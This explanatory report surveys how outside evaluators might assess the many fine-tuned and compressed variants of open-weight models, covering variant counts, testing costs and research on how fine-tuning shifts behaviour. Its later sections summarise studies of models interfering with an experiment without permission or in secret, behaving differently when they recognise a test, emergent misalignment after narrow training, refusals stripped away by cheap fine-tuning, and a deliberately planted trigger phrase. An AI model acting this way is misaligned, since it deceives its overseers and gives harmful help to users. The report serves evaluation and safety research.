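# How outside evaluators can assess fine-tuned AI models when there are too many to test

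## Derivative models and outside evaluation

A derivative model, or variant, is an AI model made by altering an existing one. The change can be small, such as storing the model's numbers less precisely so that it fits on cheaper machines, or large, such as extensive further training that gives it new skills. Outside evaluators are government institutes, non-profits and specialist firms that test AI models independently of the companies that develop them. They examine a few models at a time, while other people produce variants of those models far faster than anyone could test them. An evaluator therefore has to decide what, if anything, it can conclude about the rest from its result on one model.

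A language model consists mainly of its weights, which are numbers that training gradually adjusts until the model's output is close to what its trainers want. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026, and the model has 744 billion weights, according to Z.ai's *GLM-5* repository. Z.ai put the weights on the internet for anyone to download, and anyone who has them can run, copy or change the model. At least four outside bodies have since tested GLM-5.2, and people with no connection to Z.ai have begun to alter it.

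### How people make variants

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller dataset. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025) explains that the data can consist of labelled examples, each pairing an input with the output the trainer wants. Training then adjusts the model's weights to make that output more probable. In reinforcement learning, the trainer scores the model's outputs instead of supplying answers to copy, and training strengthens the behaviour that scored well. Full fine-tuning can change all the weights, so it needs enough hardware to update the entire model and produces a new set of weights as large as the original.

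Training an adapter takes less compute than full fine-tuning. The usual method, low-rank adaptation or LoRA, freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. For a large grid of weights W, LoRA learns two thin grids, B and A, and the altered model uses W + BA in place of W. If W is 6,144 by 6,144, LoRA at rank 32 (the width of the thin grids) trains about 393,000 numbers, roughly 1% of the 37.7 million that full fine-tuning would adjust. Adapter files are often only tens of megabytes, and a user can swap one for another without reloading the base model, as the University of Virginia's *A Lesson Module for Graduate AI Agents Course* notes.

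Merging needs no training data. It combines the weights of two or more models of the same design, in the simplest case by averaging the corresponding weights.

Quantising keeps the same weights but stores each with fewer bits. The weights of GLM-5.2 take up nearly 1,400 gibibytes at sixteen bits each, while a four-bit version that FriendliAI lists takes up about 405. The maker of the four-bit version did no fine-tuning and used 512 sample texts only to calibrate the rounding.

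Pruning removes parts of the model. GLM-5.2 suits pruning because each of its main layers contains 256 sub-networks, or "experts", and a small router that picks eight of them for each piece of text. In *GLM-5.2-504B*, the pseudonymous developer 0xSero scored the experts by how much they contributed to the output and kept only the top 168 in each layer, which cut the model to about 504 billion weights. The routers had learned to choose among 256 experts, so 0xSero then retrained only the routers to reproduce the original model's word-by-word predictions. Finally, 0xSero quantised the model.

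That repair step is a case of distilling, in which one model (the student) learns from the output of another (the teacher). The student and teacher shared most of their weights in this case, but distilling doesn't require them to share any. Thinking Machines, an American company, used data from several open models in the final training of its model Inkling, including Kimi K2.5 from the Chinese company Moonshot, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026). Comparing the weights of Inkling and Kimi K2.5 might never reveal that one was trained partly on data from the other.

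Pacchiardi and colleagues do not count better prompts, added tools or a different method of choosing each next word as changes to the model, because these do not change the weights. Evaluators still cannot ignore them, because all three can change how well the model performs.

A variant can have variants of its own. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) maps how models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, descend from one another. One family starts from IBM's Granite 3.1 and has 146 derivatives over five generations. Eighteen of these derive directly from IBM's model, five by fine-tuning and thirteen by quantisation. Only two of the eighteen have derivatives of their own, so most of the family descends from IBM's model through one of those two. Merged models complicate the family tree because they have more than one parent.

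### Who makes them, and who can look

When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can make variants of it. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), says the developer permanently loses the ability to monitor use, ban users, improve the safeguards on copies already in circulation or withdraw the model. An outside evaluator with enough hardware can download a variant from Hugging Face and test it without asking permission. GLM-5.2 alone has 144 quantised versions, according to 0xSero's page. But evaluators have no way to find a variant that someone keeps on a private server.

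A company that keeps its weights secret may still sell fine-tuning as a service. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* guide describes a service in which the customer uploads at least ten examples, OpenAI updates the weights on its own machines, and the customer uses the resulting model over the internet without receiving a copy. Before allowing access, OpenAI checks the model's behaviour in thirteen categories, including harassment, self-harm and instructions for illicit acts, and blocks the model if too many answers in any category fail. These checks cover what the model is willing to write, not how well it could perform a task such as breaking into a network. The customer learns which categories failed and can run further tests, but an outsider needs the consent of the customer or OpenAI to run any. Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* describes a similar service,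 in which the finished model appears in the customer's own account.

OpenAI closed its self-serve fine-tuning to new customers in May 2026 and will accept no new jobs from existing customers after January 6, 2027, though existing fine-tuned models will run until OpenAI retires their base models. Other services fall between open and closed. Thinking Machines, for example, trains adapters for open-weight models on its own hardware and then lets customers download them, so it helps make the variant but has no control over it afterwards.

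Finally, developers alter their own models, and these changes can be the largest. Z.ai states in its model card for *GLM-5.3* (2026) that the model has the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that every gain came from post-training, the stage that follows a model's first long run of training on text. Z.ai reports that scores on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, rose from 24.4 for GLM-5.2 to 54.4 for GLM-5.3. Until a developer releases such a version, outsiders can test it only by invitation. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported Z.ai's announcement that it would hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks while it tested the model and strengthened its safety controls.

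### Capability, propensity and safeguards

Evaluators measure three different things, and a change to the weights can move one of them while leaving the others alone.

A model's capability is what it can do when someone tries as hard as possible to make it succeed. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench's 41 flaws in the engine that runs web-page code in the Chrome browser. Each attempt earns credit for the stages of an attack it reaches, from crashing the program to running code of the attacker's choice. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that the model earned 21.4% of the available credit, compared with 57.2% for Mythos Preview, a closed model from the American company Anthropic. AISI tested GLM-5.2 on 70 shorter hacking tasks and found it about level with the best models of four months earlier. AISI also ran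 a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 matched Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* (2026) likewise found that the model showed good technique on bounded tasks but never succeeded on the firm's long attack scenarios.

All such figures depend on elicitation, which means drawing out a model's full ability with prompts, tools or extra training. A capability score is therefore closer to a lower bound on the model's ability than an upper bound. AISI did no special elicitation for GLM-5.2 and says its results probably understate the model's ability a little.

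Propensity is what a model tends to do in ordinary use, when nobody is pushing it. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 contains no test of propensity. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) ran one on twelve other models in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*. Each model played a research assistant in a fictional AI company that was about to run an experiment to which the assistant had objected. The researchers ran the scenario 20 times per model and had OpenAI's GPT-5.5, itself one of the twelve, sort the transcripts. Kimi K2.6, which like GLM-5.2 has open weights, interfered without permission in eleven runs, ten times openly and once in secret. By the statistical formula the researchers use, that result is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 34% to 74%, and they warn against ranking models on so few runs. A model that recognises a test may also behave differently in it, a problem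 AISI met when it examined whether three Claude models would sabotage safety research. AISI built a tool to make its simulations more like real use.

A propensity can be an ordinary fault, such as a tendency to repeat text endlessly. 0xSero tested the original GLM-5.2 and a pruned version for this on 2,000 real requests to coding assistants. The original got stuck repeating itself on 3.6% of them and the pruned version on 7.2%, although their coding scores were within four percentage points of each other in each of six programming languages. An evaluator who looked only at the coding scores would have called the models equivalent. 0xSero did too at first, after seeing no difference on an initial 50 requests.

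A safeguard is a measure that stops a model from giving harmful help. Developers build some safeguards into the weights by training the model to refuse. Others, such as a filter that screens requests to the company's website, are separate from the weights, so they don't come with a downloaded copy. CAISI gave GLM-5.2 30 openly malicious hacking requests, first plainly and then with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round refusals. The model refused most of them either way. It refused none of ten ExploitBench tasks, which ask for comparable work without stating a malicious purpose. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, the non-profit SaferAI saw no refusals on its hacking and biology tasks. These findings are compatible because whether the model refuses depends on the request. They also all concern the weights as Z.ai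 published them. CAISI did not test a copy with the refusals removed, and it describes its figures as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model.

### What a result is a result about

CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 tested a variant of the model, Z.ai's own eight-bit version, because that seems to be the one Z.ai serves to its users. To check that quantising had done no serious harm, CAISI repeated two of Z.ai's published tests, one in science and one in mathematics, and got matching results. This is reasonable evidence about capability, but it provides little evidence about whether the eight-bit and sixteen-bit versions refuse the same requests.

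A model's test results depend on how it is run as well as on its weights. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers and cautions that the same model might give different results through Z.ai's service, especially on security and safeguards. For the mathematics tests, it used a prompt that Z.ai recommends; without it, scores were 5–10% lower. On ExploitBench, it allowed 300 messages per task. Z.ai's ExploitBench score for GLM-5.2 is three points higher than CAISI's, but the two were measured with different software around the model. CAISI tested the closed American models with their surrounding filters off when measuring capability and on when measuring safeguards, so "GPT-5.5" refers to two configurations in the same assessment. Settings can matter as much as pruning. Without changing any weights, 0xSero reduced the pruned model's looping from 7.2% to 2.3% by raising the penalty on repeated words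 and excluding the least likely ones, which brought it below the original model's rate without those settings.

An evaluation result applies to one set of weights, tested with particular prompts, tools, limits and filters. If the weights change, the old result becomes a prediction about the new model, though it may be a good one. GLM-5.2's coding scores would have predicted those of its pruned descendant quite well, but its ExploitBench score would have been a poor guide to GLM-5.3, which comes from the same base model and scores more than twice as high. Fine-tuning can also weaken refusals, even when the person doing it doesn't intend that.

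The parent model's own evaluation may be limited. Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. They found that one family met all four of the approaches they propose for such models, and most met none.

Testing every variant afresh would settle the matter, if anyone could afford it. Four alternatives exist:

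- Evaluators can let a variant inherit its parent's result, treating the test of one model as evidence about the other.
- They can test the base model for what its variants could do, by fine-tuning it themselves towards the most dangerous version that others might make.
- They can sample, testing some variants and drawing conclusions about the rest.
- Or they can shorten the tests, so that the same budget covers more models with fewer questions each.

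## How many variants there are and what testing them would cost

Testing every variant would mean testing hundreds of thousands of models already online, plus a few hundred more each day from the largest family alone. The cost depends mostly on which tests the evaluator picks. For the largest family, computing could plausibly cost from a few thousand dollars to about seven million dollars a day.

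### Counting the variants

Hugging Face keeps a public record for every model on its site, and many of these records name the model's parent. Laufer and colleagues downloaded the records for their 2025 study and found 1.86 million models. They built family trees from tags that show which parent a model came from and whether the model is a fine-tune, an adapter, a merge or a quantisation. If the uploader left out the tag, the variant appears to have no parent.

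Hugging Face published its own count in August 2026. Public model repositories (the page and files for one upload) rose from 2.43 million in January to 2.96 million in August, or roughly 2,500 a day, according to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026). theCUBE Research's *State of Open Models in 2026* gives the same totals. The site had passed three million by the end of November, according to 凤凰网科技's *Hugging Face报告* (2026), a Chinese news account of the company's autumn report. AI agents are responsible for some of the growth. In September, about one in seven new repositories of all kinds, including datasets and small applications, came from software that identified itself as an agent.

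Many of those 2,500 daily uploads are irrelevant to someone testing language models. In Laufer and colleagues' data, the model with the most direct derivatives was FLUX.1-dev, which generates images, and the most downloaded model detects explicit pictures. The count for Alibaba's Qwen family is more useful because the family consists largely of language models. According to a passage of the August report reproduced by Constellation Research, Qwen had 151,448 derivatives and gained 180 to 210 a day over the first seven months of 2026. Google's models had the second-most derivatives, 82,506.

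The daily rate roughly agrees with Hugging Face's other counts. Seven months at 180 to 210 a day adds 38,000 to 45,000 variants, so the family would have had about 107,000 to 113,000 at the start of the year. In March, Hugging Face (2026) reported more than 113,000. However, Hugging Face's *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem* gives the same figure for mid-2025, which would mean the family barely grew in the second half of that year. Either one of the dates is wrong or the counting method changed. The autumn report gives a count of more than 170,000 Qwen derivatives, which implies at least 150 a day since the summer.

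Alibaba claims about twice as many, more than 300,000 derivatives. Rai (2026), in *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google*, attributes this figure to a statement the company emailed to reporters and gives no method for it. Differences in coverage probably explain part of the gap. TNW's *Qwen is the world’s most downloaded open model* points out that Hugging Face's figures leave out private deployments and models distributed elsewhere, and that Alibaba has its own distribution platform, ModelScope. CCPIT, a Chinese trade-promotion body, also presents the larger number as the total and the smaller one as the portion on Hugging Face.

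Much of the gap could also come from how derivatives are defined. Hugging Face's March report counted more than 113,000 models derived from Qwen, but over 200,000 with Qwen anywhere in their tags. If that ratio still held in August, counting by tags would have given about 268,000 models on Hugging Face alone. Alibaba's number could be accurate under a broad definition, but it is a poor basis for estimating how many models need testing.

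Even the narrower count includes many models that nobody has trained further. The August report found 28,531 conversions of Qwen models to GGUF, a file format that lets people run models on ordinary computers, usually in quantised form. Qwen's own team published only 54 of them. If all these conversions are in the count of derivatives, they make up about 19% of it. GGUF is one of several such formats, so the share of conversions is probably higher, and it seems to be growing. The number of repositories listed as containing GGUF files grew by 464% in seven months, compared with 16% for those that use Transformers, the standard software library for language models. Excluding exact re-uploads would reduce the number of distinct models further, but there seems to be no published count of them.

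An evaluator can't simply skip the conversions, because quantising can change a model's behaviour. theCUBE Research, an analyst firm, advises companies to test quantised versions separately. Even without the conversions, Qwen would gain about 160 variants a day.

### Where the downloads go

Hardly anyone uses most of these models. In the August report, 85.6% of models had fewer than 200 lifetime downloads, while 1.5% of repositories accounted for 99.2% of all downloads. That 1.5% is still about 44,000 repositories. Usage is also concentrated within this group. In Hugging Face's March report, the 200 most downloaded models accounted for 49.6% of all downloads.

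The two reports disagree about how many models are little used. In March, Hugging Face said that about half of its models had fewer than 200 downloads. New uploads can't explain the other report's figure of 85.6%, because the share would have reached only about 60% even if every model added since January had gone almost unused. The reports must have counted differently, although both found that a very small group of models dominates.

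If evaluators tested the most downloaded models, they would spend much of their time on small tools. The August report singles out all-MiniLM-L6-v2, which turns sentences into lists of numbers so that a search engine can compare them. It had 1.55 billion downloads in seven months, but it can't hold a conversation or attack a network. Models with under a billion weights account for 83% of all-time downloads, and those with over 100 billion account for 1%. Hugging Face acknowledges that automated systems inflate the figures for small models by repeatedly fetching the same file. Download totals also favour old models. Thirteen of the 25 most downloaded date from 2022, and none came out in 2026.

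Large variants are more likely to have dangerous capabilities, but there are far fewer of them, because far more people can afford to alter a small model. The AI Wire reports that most American open releases with over 100 billion weights build on Chinese models, so some of the most capable variants come from companies that an evaluator could identify and contact.

### What one evaluation costs

Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) collects the costs of published evaluations. Its main example is the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which tests models as agents that use tools to carry out tasks in many steps. The leaderboard's organisers spent about $40,000 to run nine models on nine benchmarks, a total of 21,730 task attempts. That comes to about $4,400 per model, or $1.84 per attempt. An independent reproduction cost $46,000.

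These benchmarks cover coding, web navigation, science and customer service, so the price does not include tests of hacking skill or refusals. Harder tasks cost more. In PaperBench, an agent has to reproduce the results of 20 machine-learning papers from scratch, with 12 hours on a graphics processor for each. One evaluation costs about $9,500, mostly in model fees.

The cost of running even a single benchmark varies widely. A run of GAIA, a set of tasks for general assistants, cost between $7.80 and $2,829, depending on the model, the software around it and how much text the agent could process. Claude Opus 4.1 cost 150 times as much per word of input as Gemini 2.0 Flash. More expensive runs did not reliably score better. On a benchmark of web tasks, one combination of model and software scored 40% for $1,577, while another scored 42% for $171.

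All these prices are for a single run, which may be a poor measure of an agent's reliability. On τ-bench, which simulates customer service, performance can fall from 60% on one run to 25% when the agent has to succeed consistently over eight runs. Running the whole leaderboard eight times would raise its cost from $40,000 to about $320,000.

Evaluations also take time. Under the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can follow to show that they meet their legal duties, 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. Evaluators spend part of that time checking whether scores are valid. The leaderboard's organisers found that faults in the test environment affected about 40% of runs on two of the benchmarks. On the original airline tasks in τ-bench, an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the time. Evaluators catch such problems by reading logs and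 checking how the test works, and more computing power doesn't replace that work.

### The workload

The cost of testing every new variant is:

workload = variants × (runs × cost per run + staff time)

The Qwen family grew by about 200 variants a day in early 2026. Running the leaderboard's nine benchmarks once costs about $4,400 per model, so at that rate the computing alone would cost roughly $0.9 million a day, or $324 million a year. Running them eight times on each variant would cost about $7.1 million a day. Testing the 170,000 existing Qwen derivatives just once would add a one-off cost of about $755 million.

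If one evaluator worked on each variant for the full 20 business days at $500 a day, staff would cost $10,000 a variant, more than twice the computing bill for a single run. The staffing level and daily rate are both rough assumptions, and the Code's figure is for how long an evaluation lasts, not how much labour it needs. Staff and computing together would cost $2.9 million a day with one run per variant and $9.1 million with eight, if the repeats needed no extra staff.

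Even with more money, each evaluation would still take twenty business days, or four weeks, and 5,600 new variants from a single model family would arrive in that time. To keep up with that family alone, evaluators would need to run 5,600 evaluations at once.

These figures are too high for most variants, because the leaderboard's costs reflect the prices of frontier models (the most capable available). A small model on a rented processor costs far less to run. Hugging Face's survey lists the lowest recorded price for each of seven agent benchmarks, and these total about $19. Some of those prices may be low because weak agents stopped early, but a typical small variant might also stop early.

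Static benchmarks, in which the model answers fixed questions without using tools, can also give a low cost estimate, but they are not always cheap. HELM, a large collection of them, could take up to 1,000 processor-hours for IBM's Granite-13B, or about $2,500 at the survey's rate for a modern chip. Testing 200 variants a day would cost $500,000 a day. But Perlitz and colleagues, whose work the survey describes, found that between 1/200 and 1/100 of the computing was enough to rank models in nearly the same order, which would lower the cost to between $12.50 and $25 a variant. A test that short may not detect a small difference between a variant and its parent.

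The table compares these cases for 200 variants a day. The first two rows allow 20 days of staff time per variant and the last two allow one hour.

| Tests | Computing per variant | Computing per day | Computing and staff per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine agent benchmarks at frontier prices, one run | $4,400 | $0.9 million | $2.9 million |
| The same benchmarks, eight runs | $35,600 | $7.1 million | $9.1 million |
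| Seven agent benchmarks at their lowest prices, one run | $19 | $3,900 | $16,400 |
| Shortened static benchmarks | $12.50–25 | $2,500–5,000 | $15,000–17,500 |

In the cheap cases, a year's computing would cost less than $2 million, which a government institute could conceivably afford. An hour of a person's time would then cost more than the tests on one variant, so cheap screening of every variant is feasible only if almost all of the work is automated, including downloading the model, getting it to run and spotting broken results. Such screening would also provide fairly weak evidence. A short multiple-choice test can show that a variant has lost some general ability, but it reveals little about whether the variant can carry out a long attack on a network.

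### What evaluators actually get through

No outside evaluator does anywhere near this much testing. A team that spends 20 business days on each model, one at a time, finishes about 13 a year. Ten such teams would finish 130 a year, fewer than the number of Qwen derivatives that appeared on an average day in early 2026.

Published work is on a similarly small scale. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard spent $40,000 testing nine models, and its organisers have since paused new evaluations to work on reliability. Lynch and colleagues tested twelve models. Even GLM-5.2 has far more quantised versions than outside evaluations. Testing on this scale can cover the main releases from leading developers, but almost none of the models derived from them.

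Several evaluators may also pay to test the same model. Hugging Face describes a developer, an academic group, an auditor and a journalist each paying for much the same test, because earlier testers published only a final score. If they published their full logs, the next group could start from those and spend its money on something new, such as untested variants. The survey estimates that using each expensive result twice would save more than all the methods of shortening benchmarks combined. The EvalEval Coalition, a group that works on evaluation methods, has created a common format for such logs, called Every Eval Ever.

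Delay matters as well, because interest in an open model fades quickly. According to Hugging Face's March report, engagement lasts about six weeks on average and peaks almost immediately after release. An evaluation that began on release day and took 20 business days would finish two-thirds of the way through that period. The result could still be useful because the weights would remain available, but many people would already have chosen the model and built on it.

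The share of variants with a published safety test is hard to estimate. Model cards, the descriptions that uploaders write for their models, give a very loose upper limit for tests published on a model's own page. Laufer and colleagues found that 67% of models had a card, which leaves about 613,000 without one. The median card was only about 238 words long, and many consisted of template or automatically generated text. Variants also tended to have shorter cards than their parent models. The share with a real safety test is probably far below 67% and may well be under 1%, but it can't be determined from these records, because a card may not report any test and outside evaluators may publish results elsewhere.

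## What fine-tuning changes in a model's test results

An evaluator who applies a parent model's test result to a fine-tuned variant assumes that fine-tuning did not change the tested behaviour. That assumption is poor for refusals, which ordinary fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken. It is more reliable for capability, although a variant can far outscore its parent on the task its maker trained it for. Propensity is the hardest to predict, because training on one narrow task sometimes changes how a model behaves on unrelated ones.

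### Refusals after harmless training

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat, which had both refused nearly all harmful requests. They trained the models for one epoch (a single pass through the data) using Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of everyday instructions with answers. They then gave the models 330 harmful requests, 30 from each of 11 categories that the developers' policies prohibit, and had GPT-4 score each answer from 1 to 5 for harmfulness. The share of answers with the worst score rose in every case.

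| Model | Training data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |

The starting rates differ because each dataset comes with its own system prompt, the standing instruction that precedes a conversation. Deliberate attacks raised the rates far more, with ten openly harmful examples, costing under $0.20, taking GPT-3.5 Turbo from 1.8% to 88.8%. Adding examples of refusals to the harmless data helped only partly. Adding 250 cut the Alpaca figure for GPT-3.5 Turbo from 31.8% to 21.8%, and adding 1,000 did no better.

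Both models are now old, and each figure comes from a single training recipe. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, examined how repeatable such results are. They trained adapters for two small open models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, on Alpaca and Dolly for five epochs. They repeated each run with five random seeds, which fix chance elements of training such as the order of the examples. With some further Llama runs, this produced 150 checkpoints, or saved versions. They tested these on the 440 unsafe requests in SORRY-Bench, a benchmark that counts how many requests a model fulfils.

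Fine-tuning raised that count for every combination of model and dataset, but the size of the increase depended partly on chance. After four epochs on Dolly, the Llama model fulfilled 73% of the requests with one random seed and 82% with another, a difference of about 40 requests. Scores also varied when the researchers tested the same checkpoint five times at a temperature of 0.7, which makes the choice of each next word partly random. They generally varied more for the fine-tuned models than for their parents. Raising the temperature from 0 to 0.7 made the Llama variants more harmful on average and had no clear effect on the Mistral ones. So knowing a variant's parent, data and training settings isn't enough to predict its refusal score to within a few points.

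The starting scores in this experiment should be treated with some caution because Fraser and colleagues describe both parent models as instruction-tuned (already trained to follow instructions) but link to versions without that training. Such models may fail to fulfil a request because they ramble rather than because they refuse.

In the additional runs, Fraser and colleagues trained the Llama model on its own answers to the Alpaca and Dolly questions, keeping the method otherwise the same. Safety fell much less, and it improved after one epoch on the Dolly questions. This suggests that most of the damage comes from training on content or formats unlike what the model would write, rather than from updating the weights.

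Where a model is fine-tuned also seems to matter. When Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on the same kinds of data through OpenAI's service, the resulting model was less harmful than its parent. They suspect that OpenAI adds safeguards, either during training or when the model answers, but an outsider can't see which. A parent's refusal results may therefore apply more reliably to variants made through a service like this than to variants made from downloaded weights.

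### Longer training and unreliable judges

Refusals can also recover as training goes on. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four Llama and Qwen models, with one to eight billion weights, on five datasets: Alpaca, school mathematics, multiple-choice school science, harder science questions with reasoning, and yes-or-no questions about a text. All but Alpaca have answers that a program can check, so the researchers could see whether a model had learned its task. They tried four adapter settings for each combination of model and dataset and saved a checkpoint after each of five epochs. They then asked the checkpoints 1,840 safety questions from four sources and used Llama Guard 3, a Meta model that classifies content as safe or unsafe, to judge the answers.

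Harmfulness often rose in the first epoch or two and then fell. By the last epoch, both of the eight-billion-parameter models were about as safe as their parents, and only the smallest Llama model had become more harmful on average. The four-billion-parameter Qwen model started with an unusually high harmfulness rate of 27.0% and mostly became less harmful. Its most accurate version after mathematics training had a rate of 8.5%. The last checkpoints were generally the best at their tasks, so people would be most likely to publish them.

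Vishnubhotla and colleagues don't know why safety recovered. Qi and colleagues may have tested their models when safety was near its lowest, after one epoch, but Fraser and colleagues saw no recovery over five epochs, though they used different models and a different judge. Evaluators therefore can't reliably tell from the length of training whether a variant still refuses harmful requests.

Some of the highest harmfulness scores were errors. After training on the multiple-choice science questions, the share of answers marked harmful rose from 6.8% to 35.8% for the most accurate version of the larger Qwen model, and from 27.0% to 48.7% for that of the smaller one. These models had learned to answer with a single letter, and many of them also answered harmful requests that way. Llama Guard marked many of these replies as unsafe, even though a single letter gives no useful help with a harmful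 request. This is probably because its training data included few exchanges like these.

Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend always measuring the output's perplexity, which is how improbable the text is according to a separate language model. If perplexity is high, the output may be garbled and the safety score meaningless. They also suggest rewriting safety questions in the format a variant was trained on, such as multiple choice, so that the test is closer to how people use that variant.

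Two judges can also disagree because they measure different things. SORRY-Bench's judge checks whether a model complied, while Llama Guard checks whether the answer is harmful, and a model can respond to a bad request with a harmless explanation of the risks. For the smallest Llama model trained on Alpaca, compliance rose between the first and last epochs while harmfulness fell. The choice of prompts can also reverse a conclusion. After mathematics training, the eight-billion-weight Llama model was safer than its parent on SORRY-Bench but less safe on another set of clearly harmful prompts.

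Evaluators therefore need to test a variant and its parent with the same questions, judge and settings, so looking up the parent's published score isn't enough.

### Variants that people have published

Most of this evidence comes from variants that researchers made themselves under controlled conditions. Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, instead downloaded published variants from Hugging Face. They mainly wanted to test a repair for weakened safeguards, but they first measured the variants without it. They set aside about 60% of the 12,538 prompts from 15 benchmarks for building the repair and scored the models on the rest. Three AI judges labelled the answers by majority vote.

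The table shows the average difference between the variants and the instruction-tuned model of the same family, in percentage points. A negative number means the variants did worse.

| What the tests measured | Llama-3.2-1B family (8 models) | Qwen3-1.7B family (4 models) |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing harmful requests | −4.9 | +0.7 |
| Refusing to help with cyber attacks | −4.8 | −2.3 |
| Accepting harmless requests | +2.6 | −20.1 |
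| General knowledge and reasoning | −9.5 | −9.2 |

One of the eight Llama models is Meta's own version from before instruction training, which makes it an ancestor of the reference model rather than a variant. Without it, the average loss on harmful requests shrinks from 4.9 points to 3.1, and the loss on cyber attacks from 4.8 to 0.6. The loss of general capability barely changes, at 9.0 points.

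Average changes in refusals obscure large differences between variants. Among the seven true Llama variants, the change on harmful requests ranged from 14.2 points worse to 6.2 points better. A variant's purpose did not reliably predict its safety. A Llama variant whose maker tried to remove its refusals lost only 1.9 points, while a Qwen variant for coding lost 13.5 and another Qwen variant, named "hh_harmful", lost 2.7. All four Qwen variants also refused more harmless requests than their parent, by between 9 and 30 points. This was the main fault in the Qwen family, and a test that looked only for harmful answers would have missed it.

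All twelve small models scored below their reference models on general knowledge and reasoning, whereas refusals increased in some cases and decreased in others. These results can't be generalized to all published variants, because twelve models is a small sample and Han and Takahashi chose well-documented ones from a much larger pool, deliberately including some that were unsafe.

### Emergent misalignment

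Emergent misalignment is broad misbehaviour that appears after training on a narrow task. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 when they fine-tuned GPT-4o to write code with security holes without mentioning them. When asked about subjects unrelated to code, the model sometimes praised Nazis, gave dangerous medical advice or said it wanted to take over the world. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the original experiment found no such effect after training on secure code, or on insecure code that the user had requested for teaching. This suggested that the apparent intent behind the code mattered more than the code itself.

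The size of the effect depended on the questions. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that the headline rate of 20% came from eight questions the original team picked because they produced interesting answers. On 48 questions fixed in advance, the rate was 6%.

Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and on 12 open models with up to 671 billion weights. They made two variants of each model, one trained on insecure code and one on secure code, to separate the effect of the insecure code from the effect of fine-tuning itself. The test was a set of 240 unfinished sentences, such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". Each model completed every sentence three times, and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 scored the completions from 0 to 10.

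GPT-4o again became misaligned. Among the open models, only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B did so in both training runs, and three others did in one of the two. DeepSeek-V3.1, the largest, scored 3.1 and 4.4 points below the version trained on secure code, and Qwen3-235B scored about one point below. Larger models were generally more susceptible, with a correlation of 0.67 between size and effect, and no model under 200 billion weights showed the effect consistently. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) fits this pattern, reporting that alignment scores fell after insecure-code training in all four of its large models, including GPT-4.1 and Qwen3.5-397B. Finding no misalignment in a small variant is therefore weak evidence about a large one, even if both had the same training data.

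The subject of the training data matters too. When Schreiber and Goldstein trained on reckless medical advice instead of code, all 12 models they tested scored worse for alignment. This is partly to be expected, since the test sentences are about harm and safety and the models had just learned to be careless about both. Seven of the 12 also became less truthful on a separate test of common misconceptions, which is a better sign that the misbehaviour had spread.

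When models were fine-tuned on code, the misalignment usually appeared late, after the affected models had learned an average of 93% of the task. A developer could therefore often have avoided it by stopping training early. An outside evaluator normally sees only the version the developer chose to publish.

An evaluator can also miss the problem by asking only standard questions. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of insecure code and ordinary, helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the data was insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of the standard questions. When the system prompt included an instruction to format answers as Python code, the rate was 25.0%, and it was still 22.3% when only 20% of the data was insecure code. Training afterwards on 10,000 examples of good behaviour did not remove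 the effect.

Even a harmless topic can trigger misaligned answers. In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish dishes containing poison and the rest harmless. The model behaved well on general questions, and its truthfulness score was unchanged. But when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none for a road trip. They also found that GPT-4.1, after training on the "teaching" version of the insecure code, misbehaved if a prompt mentioned educational purposes, which the original tests had not tried.

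Someone can also plant a trigger on purpose. In 2023, Qi and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to answer harmful requests only if they contained a secret phrase. The model gave the most harmful kind of answer to 4.2% of harmful requests without the phrase and 63.3% of those with it.

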